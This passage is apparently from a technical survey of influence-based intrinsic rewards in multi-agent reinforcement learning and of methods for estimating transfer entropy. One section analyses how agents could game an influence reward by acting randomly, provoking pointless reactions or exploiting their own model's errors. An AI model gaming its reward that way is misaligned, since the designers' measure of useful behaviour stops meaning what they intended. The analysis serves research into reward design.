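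The groups with influencers eventually collected the most reward in both games. In one Cleanup run with a single influencer, Jaques and colleagues could see how the influence worked. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples, but the influencer moved only when it was going after one. When it set off towards an apple outside another agent's field of view, that agent could tell an apple was there and changed its plans. When the influencer stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the dance bees use to tell each other about food.

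The arrangement resembles relay, with the apple as the signal and A, the influencer, passing it on. A's reward depends on what $z$ contains. In the paper's main formula, $z$ is everything B sees and remembers. B cannot tell from this whether there is an apple, so A could be either moving or still, and A is rewarded for the difference its action makes to B's behavior. If $z$ also includes A's own view, and A always goes after visible apples, then A has no likely alternative action and earns almost nothing.

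In a simpler test, one agent could use a special action to free another from a box or eat from an endless supply of apples. The standard agent never opened the box, but the agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, because a freed agent can respond to far more than a trapped one.

The best settings make the results of the main experiment harder to interpret. In Cleanup, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence whose average is not the mutual information. They also included a reward for being influenced, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to rewarding the influencer. In Harvest, they replaced the KL divergence with the logarithm of a single ratio, $p(b\mid a,z)/p(b\mid z)$, for the action B actually took. Its average is the mutual information, but it varies more from step to step. In the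 command example with a fair coin, A gains 0.85 bits when B copies it and loses 2.32 bits when B does not.

### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, each agent also sent one symbol per step, which all the others received at the next step. Earlier studies had found that self-interested agents rarely learn to use such a channel. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a separate policy for choosing symbols and added the influence reward to that policy. The policy for ordinary actions still learned from environmental reward alone.

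Agents with this reward learned faster and collected more for most of training than agents whose messages were trained on environmental reward. In the best Cleanup setting, $\alpha$ was 0 for the message policy, so senders learned to use symbols while being rewarded only for changing what listeners did, not for apples. Jaques and colleagues argue that this should still produce useful messages because listeners can ignore useless ones. A later section examines this claim.

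Jaques and colleagues then measured the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action, and took the largest value for any pair of agents. Without the influence reward, this value was almost zero. Adding the reward made it high, but only in steps when influence was at or above its mean, and influence was above its mean in less than 10% of steps. They conclude that listeners pay attention selectively, when a message is worth acting on.

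Rarely used symbols could produce the same pattern. If A in the command case plays 1 on only 10% of steps, its reward is far higher on those steps than on the rest, even though B copies A equally reliably on every step. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to check whether the same symbol has different effects in different situations.

Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more reward from the environment. Across 100 combinations of training settings and seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the idea that the messages carried useful information. But some settings probably produced better agents than others, and better agents might both respond more to messages and collect more apples, even if the messages contributed little.

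### Influence from a model of other agents

The first two experiments relied on access to the other agents' networks, which an agent outside a training program would not have. In the third experiment, each agent therefore had a second network, called a model of other agents, that learned to predict everyone's next action from their last actions and from what the agent itself could see. The agent estimated its influence by feeding the model alternatives to its own action and comparing the predictions. Because the model predicted actions one step ahead, every agent could influence every other, and none had to act first.

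Agents earned this reward only for influencing others they could see, because predictions about the rest were less accurate. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction could encourage agents to stay close together. The comparison agents learned the same model for predicting others but earned no influence reward. Learning to predict others helped somewhat, and adding the influence reward helped further.

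The final collective rewards for the three experiments, together with the best earlier result, were as follows.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Averse to inequality (earlier best) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a model of others | 392 | 588 |

Taken together, these results are better than the previous state of the art, as Jaques and colleagues present them, but no single version of the influence agents beat the inequality-averse agents in both games. The version with a model of other agents did better than the inequality-averse agents in Cleanup and worse in Harvest, and the reverse was true of the other two versions. However, the inequality-averse agents could see everyone's rewards, while the influence agents saw only actions.

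The Harvest figures leave out every run in which one agent failed to learn to collect apples. These runs have very high total reward because the apples last longer with one fewer agent eating them. Jaques and colleagues also multiplied collective reward by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored higher than their baselines. Agents trained directly on the group's total reward did much worse on equality. In Cleanup, whenever a group trained this way scored more than 20 points, at least one agent's reward was zero or negative.

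### Is the influence causal?

The causal claim is sound when the program has access to B's network, because it can then intervene on the network. It changes A's action or message while holding B's view and memory fixed, then reads off the new probabilities. In the shared signal case, B ignores A, so the probabilities would not change and A would earn 0. Jaques and colleagues call the comparison counterfactual because it concerns one particular situation rather than an average over many.

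An agent learns its model of other agents only from what it has observed, but it can avoid the outside observer's weakness because it knows the inputs to its own action. A common cause can link A's action to B's only through something A sees or remembers. If the model holds all of this fixed, the remaining variation in A's action comes from A's own random choices, so each choice works like a small experiment on B.

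A's occasional mistakes in showing the signal are choices of this kind. B repeats these mistakes in the relay case but not in the shared-signal case. Because A knows what the signal was, it can use its model to tell the two cases apart, which someone with a record of only the two agents' actions could not do.

The argument requires several things:

- **The model must include every input to A's action, including memory.** Jaques and colleagues write that A's current view would be enough in their causal diagram, though their model receives memory too. For agents that remember, the view alone can fail. If both agents saw a signal several steps ago and are still acting on it, it is a common cause that neither can now see.
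- **A must sometimes act differently in the same situation.** If it never does, the model has no evidence about the alternatives and can only guess.
- **A's random choices must be its own.** Nothing in A's view or memory would reveal a random seed that it shared with B.
- **The model must hold fixed only things that A's action has not already changed.** Otherwise it could remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure.
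- **The model's predictions must be accurate**, which is a problem of estimation in its own right.

Holding A's inputs fixed also has the drawback that Janzing and colleagues identified in conditional mutual information. A perfectly reliable messenger, like A in relay, would get no influence reward from its own model, while one that sometimes made mistakes would get some.

### Later tests in the same games

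A later master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020), had less favourable results. Heemskerk trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest with a newer algorithm, PPO, and combined rewards for curiosity and empowerment. The thesis reports no conclusive evidence that the extra rewards changed the outcome, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. However, Heemskerk did not tune the training settings, and these games are sensitive to them.

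Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, tuned the settings for each method. They gave all five agents in a group the influence reward, calculated from a model of other agents. In Cleanup, these agents did only marginally better than agents trained by PPO with no extra reward, and about as well as agents given a curiosity reward, which encourages them to seek out what they predict badly. Agents that could see each other's rewards and had a built-in preference for how to share them did better, partly because they specialized in either cleaning or eating and were good at it. In Harvest, most methods performed similarly.

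These results do not show that the original ones were wrong. Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps to see which methods learn quickly, whereas Jaques and colleagues phased in the influence reward over tens or hundreds of millions of steps. But if a reward for influencing others works no better than a reward for curiosity, some of the influence reward's benefit may come from making agents explore.

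By 2026 there were other ways to get agents to cooperate without showing them each other's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use those predictions to judge how well others are doing. Mohamed and colleagues cite the influence reward as an alternative but don't test it. They chose settings on three seeds and reported results from eight new ones, which is stricter than reporting results from the same seeds used to choose the settings.

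They also found that collective reward, the main score in the 2018 experiments, can hide a very unequal division of labour. In their version of Cleanup, agents in the most productive group could see everyone's true rewards. The group's two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. A group of inequality-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected about 12% less in total, but each member did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

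### Influence on what happens to another agent

An agent can also help another without changing the other's decisions. Suppose B keeps trying to walk through a door that opens only while A stands on a switch. A determines whether B gets through, but B does the same thing whether or not A is on the switch, so A's influence on B's action is 0.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward this kind of influence. Their method, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), measures A's effect on B's transitions, meaning how B's state changes from one step to the next. If $s$ stands for a state, $a$ for an action and $s'_B$ for B's next state, the reward is

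$$c^{\text{EITI}}=\log_2\frac{p(s'_B\mid s_A,a_A,s_B,a_B)}{p(s'_B\mid s_B,a_B)}$$

The numerator is the probability of B's next state given both agents' states and actions. The denominator is the probability of that same next state given only B's state and action. On average, the reward equals the conditional mutual information between A's state and action and B's next state, given B's state and action.

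If A stands on the switch half the time that B is at the door, A earns 1 bit when B gets through. If A stands there only one time in a hundred, it earns 6.64 bits. The reward is therefore greatest for rare interactions, which agents exploring separately would seldom discover.

B's action appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so EITI doesn't count influence that works by changing which action B chooses. If B's position depends only on its own moves, A earns nothing in command, where the reward of Jaques and colleagues would give it 0.531 bits. EITI rewards A for its position as well as its action, so A can earn the reward by standing still in the right place.

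Wang and colleagues tested EITI in a maze with two rooms, where agents earned a reward only if both reached the far room. One agent had to hold the door open with a switch on the near side, then the other had to do the same from the far side. Agents with EITI learned to do this, but agents with the reward of Jaques and colleagues, plus a curiosity bonus that Wang and colleagues added, did not. The task suits EITI because the hard part is discovering what the switches do.

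EITI doesn't distinguish useful interactions from useless ones. In a maze with three doors, only one leading to a reward, agents with EITI still gave all three equal attention after 7,400 training updates. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, EDTI, which scales the effect on B's transitions by how much reward B can expect afterwards. Agents with EDTI took longer to settle but eventually focused on the door that led to the reward.

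*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) compared these methods on similar tasks, with ten runs each. In push-box, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. In secret room, both had to reach the right room through doors controlled by switches. Fayad and Ibrahim's own method rewards an agent for behaviour that helps its teammates approach their learning targets, and for trying unfamiliar combinations of actions.

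| Reward | Push-box: average score (standard deviation) | Secret room: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on actions (Jaques and colleagues) | 87 (66) | 25% |
| Influence on transitions (EITI) | 75 (79) | 46% |
| Influence on transitions and value (EDTI) | 136 (45) | 34% |
| Fayad and Ibrahim | 147 (34) | 68% |

Influence on transitions again worked better than influence on actions when the task involved doors and switches. In push-box, the difference between the two was far too small to be meaningful with ten runs and such large standard deviations. EDTI did worse than EITI in the secret room, contrary to what Wang and colleagues found in their version of the task.

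### Newer influence rewards

Later methods reward influence on other agents' learning, on their returns or on the state of the environment, as listed in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity, so that agents reward their peers for leading them to unfamiliar states. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) uses a measure of causal influence when training teams of language models, to stop some models from leaving the work to others.

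A common criticism of the original reward is that agents earn it whether or not they or their targets benefit from the influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this criticism and instead has agents maximize control over their own future states. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, keep the influence reward but reduce it when the team's prospects get worse. They also count effects beyond a teammate's next move, since an agent that steps aside may not change that move but may let the teammate reach a better position a few steps later.

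MAGIC uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what happens to A's teammates after A's actual action and after up to 64 alternatives. The reward depends on how far apart the simulated futures are. In a game where agents chase prey, the full method scored 57.6, compared with 47.3 without the adjustment for the team's prospects and 41.8 when looking only one step ahead. On six battles from the video game StarCraft, its average win rate was 86.0%, compared with 78.1% for an earlier one-step influence reward and 73.3% for the same learning algorithm with no extra reward.

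MAGIC draws its alternatives from all the actions available to A, however rarely A takes them. An agent that always does the same thing can therefore still earn the reward if a different action would have changed its teammates' future. The measure is closer to potential influence and no longer penalizes a reliable messenger, but it relies more heavily on the model's predictions for actions that A rarely or never takes, for which there is the least training data.

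*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again draws alternative actions from A's current policy. Its method predicts how much A's action will change the parts of the environment that respond directly to actions, then subtracts the average change that A's policy would produce in the same situation. An action earns a positive reward if it changes more than this average, and a negative one if it changes less. In any given situation, these rewards average to zero over A's policy, so A can't raise their average just by varying what it does, as it sometimes can with the reward of Jaques and colleagues.

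## How an influence reward can be earned by noise

On average, the influence reward pays an agent the mutual information between its own action and another agent's response, so the entropy of A's actions puts a ceiling on what A can earn:

$$I(A;B\mid z)=H(A\mid z)-H(A\mid B,z)\le H(A\mid z)$$

Here $z$ is the situation that the calculation holds fixed. If the designer draws the alternatives from A's own policy, as Jaques and colleagues do, a fully predictable A earns no reward, no matter how readily others would obey it. A can raise the upper limit on its reward by acting less predictably, whether or not that helps anyone.

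### Why the rare action pays more

If A plays 1 on only 10% of steps in the command case, it earns 1.79 bits for playing 1, 0.04 bits for playing 0 and 0.211 bits on average. B plays 1 on 18% of steps overall. The rare action earns more because a 1 from A raises that chance to 90%, while a 0 only lowers it to 10%.

A learning algorithm that reinforces actions followed by high reward will make A play 1 more often. As A plays 1 more often, B's average behaviour changes, and the extra reward for playing 1 shrinks.

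| How often A plays 1 | Reward for playing 1 | Reward for playing 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.44 bits | 0.0005 bits | 0.025 bits |
| 10% | 1.79 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.211 bits |
| 30% | 0.99 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.456 bits |
| 50% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.531 bits |

The reward stops favouring 1 only when A chooses between the two actions at random with equal probability, at which point each earns 0.531 bits.

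If $q$ is the probability that A plays 1, and $D_1$ and $D_0$ are the rewards for the two actions, the slope of the mutual information is

$$\frac{dI}{dq}=D_1-D_0$$

Changing $q$ also changes the average behaviour against which both rewards are measured, but the extra term this introduces is zero. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for EITI, their reward for influence on transitions. An algorithm that favours the action with the higher reward therefore increases the mutual information itself. Raising $q$ from 10% to 11% adds about 0.017 bits.

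The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds channel capacity by the same logic, but it only computes the random policy, while an agent trained on the influence reward has to follow it.

How much noise A will produce depends on how much environmental reward it loses by doing so. Suppose playing 1 is a mistake that loses A some of that reward, and the designer gives A $\beta$ points per bit of influence. If each step stands alone, A does best to make the mistake on 10% of steps when each mistake loses it $1.75\beta$, and never to make it when the loss is more than $2.54\beta$. The influence reward for playing 1 approaches that limit as the action becomes rarer. In Cleanup, the best weight on the influence reward for agents with a model of others was 0.620. At that weight, and with a partner as responsive as B, a rare, surprising action would have earned more than an apple.

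The ceiling includes all variation that $z$ doesn't predict, and some of that variation is useful, such as when an influencer's movements reveal apples that B can't see. Random actions would earn A as much reward if B responded to them equally, but B has no reason to keep responding to them if it learns from the reward for collecting apples. When A uses its own model of others, only A's random choices count, so the incentive to act randomly should be strongest in that version. Yet agents trained with that version collected the most apples in Cleanup.

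### Do trained agents randomize?

Jaques and colleagues report no influencer that earned its reward by acting randomly. The one they describe in most detail moved only when it was going after an apple, which is nearly the opposite of acting randomly. However, they looked for explanations in high-scoring runs, and a random influencer would probably have lowered its group's score.

The experiment with messages also measured speaker consistency, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably an agent pairs each symbol with one of its own actions. Random symbols would have scored close to zero. Agents with the influence reward scored higher than agents without it.

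The training settings provide more indirect evidence. Standard agents receive a small bonus for keeping their actions varied, and the experimenters tuned its size for each type of agent. If the influence reward also added randomness, agents that earned it should need a smaller bonus. For agents rewarded for influence through actions, the best bonus was about a seventh of the standard agents' in Cleanup and about a third in Harvest. But for agents with a model of others, where the effect should be larger, it was the same as the standard agents' in Cleanup and three times as large in Harvest.

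The closest evidence is the poor performance of the realized-influence agents that van der Heiden and colleagues tested, but those agents also differed from the others in training method. The incentive has therefore been proved, but the behaviour it should produce has not yet been cleanly demonstrated. A cleaner test would compare the entropy of influencers' actions, which Jaques and colleagues do not report, with that of similar agents trained without the reward.

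### Reactions that help nobody

An agent can also earn the reward by provoking large reactions that serve no purpose. In Cleanup and Harvest, B might learn to dodge the beam whenever A turns to face it. A could then collect influence by turning towards B and away again, or by blocking B's path on some steps and not others. These actions are harder to ignore than a meaningless symbol because B would do worse if it didn't react.

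Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the result may depend on the task and the weight of the reward. In their test with the trapped agent, the influence reward spiked when the box opened. The influencer could not shut the box again. If it could have, it might have earned the reward repeatedly by shutting and reopening the box.

EITI gives clearer evidence that agents can earn influence rewards from useless interactions. Its agents kept giving three doors equal attention in a maze where only two of the six pairings of a switch with a door it opened were relevant to the goal.

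EITI can also reward unreliability. If A always stands on the switch that opens a door for B, B's success is certain and A earns 0. A earns the most by standing there at random half the time. It then earns 1 bit whether B gets through or is left outside, because both outcomes depended equally on A.

Another frequently mentioned example is transfer empowerment, the capacity from one agent's actions to what another perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues built a game opponent that calculated its best move exactly, without training, and transfer empowerment was the smallest of three terms in the calculation. They note that an opponent guided by this term alone would move closer to the player, but their experiments always combined it with at least one other. When the opponent blocked the player, it did so because of a different term, which rewarded it for reducing the player's options. Jaques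 and colleagues simplify these experiments when they write that agents trained with transfer empowerment "simply tend to stay near the player".

Transfer empowerment does not always favour closeness either. In a level where the opponent could fire distant turrets by stepping on triggers, it peaked on the far side of a wall, on and around the triggers for turrets that could hit the player.

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a companion designed to help the player. Had it maximized only its own options, it would have stayed in the middle of a room and avoided corridors, where it could move in fewer directions. With a weight of at least 0.3 on transfer empowerment, it followed the player through them. The designers wanted this, since a companion has to be within reach to help. But the companion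 can score well on transfer empowerment just by staying near the player, whether or not it helps. Transfer empowerment does not reward noise, because it measures potential influence.

### Errors in the model of other agents

When agent A estimates its influence on B from a model, its reward depends on the model's predictions, and B's real responses affect the reward only through the model's training. Suppose B ignores A and plays 0 and 1 equally often. A has tried a rare action five times, and B happened to play 1 after four of them. A model that reproduced these frequencies would predict 1 with probability 0.8 after that action, and A would receive a reward of about 0.28 bits for an action with no effect. With five tries, an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, has a 3/8 probability of occurring by chance.

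Such errors do not cancel out, because a KL divergence is never negative. When the true influence is zero, any mistake about how B's responses differ can only raise the estimate. A learning agent then repeats whichever actions the model overrates, which is worse than the noise in the reward that Jaques and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model.

This error partly corrects itself, because the more often A plays the overrated action, the more evidence the model gets that B doesn't respond to it. But B is learning too, so the model is always somewhat out of date. Whether agents exploit such errors in practice is unknown. In a simulator, one could check by comparing the model's estimate of influence with the influence calculated from B's own network.

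Rewarding an agent only for influence on agents it can see reduces such errors but encourages agents to stay close together. Jaques and colleagues accept this on the grounds that people also like to spend time near each other.

### Comparison with curiosity

Curiosity rewards are known to be vulnerable to noise. An agent that seeks out what it predicts badly may stop in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next image. Kölle and colleagues discuss this "noisy TV problem" in their work on combining curiosity with influence.

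An influence reward gives A an incentive to make its own noise, but only if another agent reacts to it. It doesn't attract A to static on a screen, because A's actions don't affect the static. Better learning doesn't remove the incentive to make noise. A curious agent loses interest in anything it can learn to predict, while A in the command case could earn 0.531 bits a step indefinitely, even with a perfect model of B.

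B's own learning is the main check, since reacting to coin tosses usually wastes effort. That check weakens if B also has a reason to be influenced. The plasticity-seeking agent that Lucas and Precup studied chose a room full of useless randomness because it offered more to respond to. If paired with an influence-seeking A, such an agent would readily respond to coin tosses. In Cleanup, Jaques and colleagues' best setting for influence through actions included a reward for being influenced, so both agents could have gained from such an arrangement, although the influencer they describe did not settle into it.

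### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make the influence reward small. In the example above, halving $\beta$ halves the amount of task reward an agent can lose through a mistake before the mistake stops being worthwhile. It also halves the reward for useful influence, and no single weight suits every task. The best weights that Jaques and colleagues found ranged from 0.146, for influence through actions in Cleanup, to 4.825, for messages in Harvest.

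Jaques and colleagues also raised the weight gradually, over about 140 million steps in the experiment on actions. This lets agents learn something about the task before the influence reward becomes large, but the incentive to randomize is at full strength by the end. Lowering the weight to zero later would remove that incentive, but any coordination the reward had supported might fade too.

Another approach is to fix the distribution of alternative actions in advance. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which measures an agent's influence on its environment, weights all actions equally so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's policy. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for influence between agents. Both papers also use equal weights because their training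 data come from a mixture of old policies, so there is no single policy from which to draw the alternatives.

When A's alternative actions are weighted equally, A gains nothing in command by randomizing, but the equal weights can increase the reward for provocation. Suppose A can wait, turn or shove, and B jumps aside only when shoved. If the alternatives are weighted by A's own policy, constant shoving earns 0 because B's jumps become predictable. With equal weights, each shove earns 1.58 bits and each other action earns 0.58, so A does best to shove B at every step.

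The two papers avoid this by averaging equally over all the actions A could take, which gives 0.92 bits in this example whatever A does. The reward then depends only on the situation, and A earns it by staying close enough to shove. Equal weighting also relies on a model's predictions for actions that A may rarely have tried.

A designer can instead reward only influence that leads to something valuable. EDTI, the second method of Wang and colleagues, multiplies the effect on B's transition by the value of where B ends up, so a doorkeeper who is there half the time gets more reward for letting B in than for leaving B outside. EDTI also favors rarity less than EITI does. When B gets through, EITI gives 6.64 bits to a doorkeeper who is there one time in a hundred and 1 bit to one who is there half the time, while the corresponding factors in EDTI are 0.99 and 0.5. A doorkeeper who never fails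 still gets nothing from this part of the reward.

EDTI needs access to the other agents' value functions during training, and those functions take time to learn. In the two-room maze, EITI picked out the important switches and doors within 100 training updates, while EDTI needed about 2,100. EITI also did better in tasks where every interaction led towards the goal, so there was nothing to filter out. Kölle and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one small task, with three runs per method. Multiplying influence by the influenced agent's reward gave the best returns, but plain influence led to more exploration.

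The last remedy is to reward only influence through messages. Jaques and colleagues argue that this rules out non-cooperative influence, because a listener can ignore any symbol and its actions are trained only on environmental reward. If A sends random symbols, B gains nothing by reacting, so the mutual information should fall to zero as B learns. To keep receiving the influence reward, A has to send symbols that vary with something useful to B.

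This works only after B has learned which symbols to ignore. An untrained network may react to anything, so noise can earn the influence reward for a while. Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker who sent unreliable messages would lose its influence over time. In a single encounter, the speaker might keep its influence. The restriction also excludes useful influence that doesn't pass through a message, such as opening the box for a trapped agent.

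## Estimating influence from limited data

The figures above for command, relay and the other small cases come from known probabilities. Anyone who studies real agents has to estimate the probabilities from a finite record, which tends to make the estimated transfer entropy too high. As a result, two unconnected agents usually seem to influence each other a little.

### Why short records exaggerate influence

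Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and calculates its entropy from the proportion of heads. The estimate is 1 bit, the true value, if exactly five tosses land heads and less than 1 bit otherwise. Over many sets of ten tosses, it averages 0.92 bits. *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (2018) explains that, in general, entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so errors in either direction lower the average estimate. The shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tosses.

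Transfer entropy subtracts the estimated entropy of B's next action given both agents' pasts from the estimate given B's past alone. Using both pasts splits the same data into more, smaller groups, so that estimate falls further below the true entropy, and the difference is too large. If every combination of pasts occurs only once, each has a single recorded continuation, so B looks perfectly predictable and all the entropy left after accounting for B's own past is counted as A's influence.

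Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, derived the approximate size of the error for two series that are random and unrelated. If each agent has $C$ possible actions and the analyst uses $k$ steps of the target's history, $l$ steps of the source's and $N$ steps of data, the average estimate is

$$\frac{C^k\,(C^l-1)\,(C-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

when it should be zero. For two actions and equal history lengths, this gives the following requirements.

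| Steps of history for each agent | Possible combinations of pasts | Steps of data needed to bring the error down to 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 144 |
| 2 | 16 | 866 |
| 3 | 64 | 4,040 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 71,600 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 76 million |

In Kirkley's simulations with two actions and three-step histories, the estimated transfer entropy between unrelated series was about 35% of its maximum with 100 steps and still about 5% with 1,000. Having more possible actions also inflates the estimate. With 25 actions, it was still 20–25% of its maximum after 10,000 steps.

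Conditioning on other agents requires even more data. Each agent with two possible actions doubles the number of groups when its last action is added to the conditioning set. With one-step histories, bringing the error down to 0.01 bits takes 144 steps with no other agents in the conditioning set and about 148,000 with ten. Long histories and full conditioning protect against false influence in theory, but they often require more data than is available.

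Estimates also scatter around their average. Tsur and colleagues describe a result for the counting method in which the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the record if there is no influence, but only with the square root of the length if there is some. In the second case, a hundred times more data makes the estimate ten times more precise.

Less is known about agents whose memory has no fixed limit, such as one whose chance of acting depends on how long ago it last acted. Santana and Ferreira (2026) prove in *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* that estimates based on counting still converge to the true value for many such processes. Their proof requires, roughly, that every action keep some minimum probability after any past and that the effect of the distant past fade quickly. An agent that never takes some action, like A in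 unused command, violates the first requirement. The process must also be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, which excludes agents that are still learning.

### Counting

The "plug-in" method replaces each probability with its observed frequency. It suits agents with few actions and short memories, but it tends to underestimate entropy. The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(m-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits to each estimated entropy, where $m$ is the number of different outcomes that occurred and $N$ is the number of observations. For ten coin tosses, this adds about 0.07 bits, roughly the size of the underestimate. The correction works poorly when many possible outcomes never occur.

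Kirkley proposes a different correction, the reduced transfer entropy, based on the length of a message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit B's actions to a receiver who already knows both agents' pasts. To use those pasts, the sender must first transmit a table of how often each action followed each history. Including A's past may shorten the encoding of B's actions, but it also lengthens the table. The reduced transfer entropy is the number of bits saved on the actions minus the number added to the table. It is negative when A's past adds more bits than it saves, so a positive value serves as a test of significance.

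Both methods require a fixed history length. Context-tree weighting, which Tsur and colleagues also review, instead builds a tree of possible histories and averages predictions based on short and long histories. It helps when the memory has a finite but unknown length, although the tree still grows exponentially with its depth.

### Nearest neighbours

For continuous data, such as positions or speeds, counting requires sorting the values into bins. Lahiri and colleagues avoided this in their study of bacteria because binning gives a nonzero transfer entropy even between uncorrelated signals. They used the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which uses the distances between data points.

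Each step of the record becomes a point whose coordinates are B's next value, B's past and A's past. The method finds the distance from each point to its $K$-th nearest neighbour, for example the fourth. It then drops some of the coordinates and counts how many points lie within that distance in the ones that remain:

$$\hat T=\psi(K)+\big\langle\psi(n_{P}+1)-\psi(n_{YP}+1)-\psi(n_{PX}+1)\big\rangle$$

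Here $n_P$ is the neighbour count using only B's past, $n_{YP}$ is the count using B's past and next value, and $n_{PX}$ is the count using both agents' pasts. The angle brackets denote an average over all points. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats. If A's past adds nothing, requiring a similar next value removes the same share of neighbours whether or not A's past is included, so the terms cancel. If A's past helps, points with similar pasts for both agents mostly have similar next values, so the requirement removes a smaller share of neighbours and the estimate is positive.

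Tsur and colleagues recommend the method for low-dimensional data because it degrades beyond about ten dimensions. Each extra step of history adds at least one dimension per agent. *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (2024) lists further conditions that bias it: long histories, samples that are not independent, and a strong correlation between source and target. A follower that closely tracks its leader would be strongly correlated with it. In one of the paper's tests, the estimate was negative, which the true value cannot be. In another, the estimate kept changing with history length, even when extrapolated to infinite data.

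Lahiri and colleagues also got an impossible negative value, −0.006 bits from growth to enzymes at the intermediate dose, and treated it as zero. Its size gives a rough idea of the method's error. The 0.0015 bits they found from enzymes to growth at the high dose is smaller than that error, so the true value may be zero as well.

### Neural estimators

Neural estimators turn the measurement into a training problem. They rely on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which writes a KL divergence, in nats, as a maximum over functions $f$:

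$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\max_f\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]\Big)$$

A neural network represents $f$. It is trained to give high scores to data from $P$ and low scores to data from $Q$, and the value it reaches is the estimate. In MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, $P$ is the distribution of real pairs of values and $Q$ is the distribution of pairs matched at random. No network can exceed the maximum, so with unlimited data MINE gives a lower bound on the mutual information. With limited data, the network can fit chance patterns in the sample and give an estimate that is too high.

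DINE extends this to directed information. It trains one network to distinguish B's real next actions from random ones using both agents' pasts, trains another to do so using only B's past, and subtracts the second network's estimate from the first's. The original version uses recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) uses transformers, the architecture behind language models, with a mask that hides future steps. Its definition of transfer entropy includes the source's current step, so it also counts simultaneous actions, as directed information does.

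The difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. In persistent B, where B repeats its last action nine times in ten and ignores A, both networks should reach 0.531 bits, which gives a transfer entropy of 0. If training stops when the network given only B's past has reached 0.4 bits and the other has reached 0.531, the estimate is 0.131 bits even though A has no influence. If only the other network falls short, the estimate is negative. Tsur and colleagues note that DINE converges on the right answer for stationary processes but has no guarantee for any finite amount of data.

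| Method | Suited to | Assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | few actions, short memory | stationary, known history length | data needed grow exponentially with history |
| Context-tree weighting | discrete actions, unknown memory | stationary, finite memory | scales badly with actions and depth |
| KSG | continuous data, few dimensions | stationary, smooth densities | long histories, strong dependence |
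| MINE | high-dimensional pairs of variables | a good enough network | may fall far below the true value |
| DINE, TREET | high-dimensional sequences | stationary, two well-trained networks | error in either direction |

### Surrogate tests

Unconnected agents seldom score exactly zero, so an analyst needs to know how high they would score by chance. The analyst can estimate this from the same data with a surrogate test.

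1. Estimate the transfer entropy from A to B in the real record.
2. Shuffle A's actions into a random order and leave B's alone. This keeps the frequency of each action but breaks any link between A's actions and B's.
3. Estimate the transfer entropy again with the same method.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
5. Count how many shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 201. The result is the p-value. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the link is significant if at most nine shuffled values match or exceed the real one.

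The upward bias affects the real and shuffled values alike, so it largely cancels. But a significant result shows only that A's and B's records are not independent. The shared signal case would pass the test as easily as the command case. In the unused command case, shuffling a row of 1s gives back the same row, so the p-value is 1 whatever B would have done.

Testing many pairs produces false links by chance. Kirkley analysed hourly air-quality readings from 18 stations in Hong Kong, which form 306 ordered pairs. Even if no station's readings helped predict another's, about 15 pairs would pass at the 0.05 level. The standard test found 93 links. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, left 32, although a threshold that low strictly requires over 6,000 shuffles per pair and Kirkley ran 1,000. The reduced transfer entropy left 20. Nobody knows the true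 network, so we can't tell from this example which count is best. Dust storms also crossed the city that month and may have affected several stations at once, and correcting for sample size doesn't remove links produced by a common cause.

### Learners that never met

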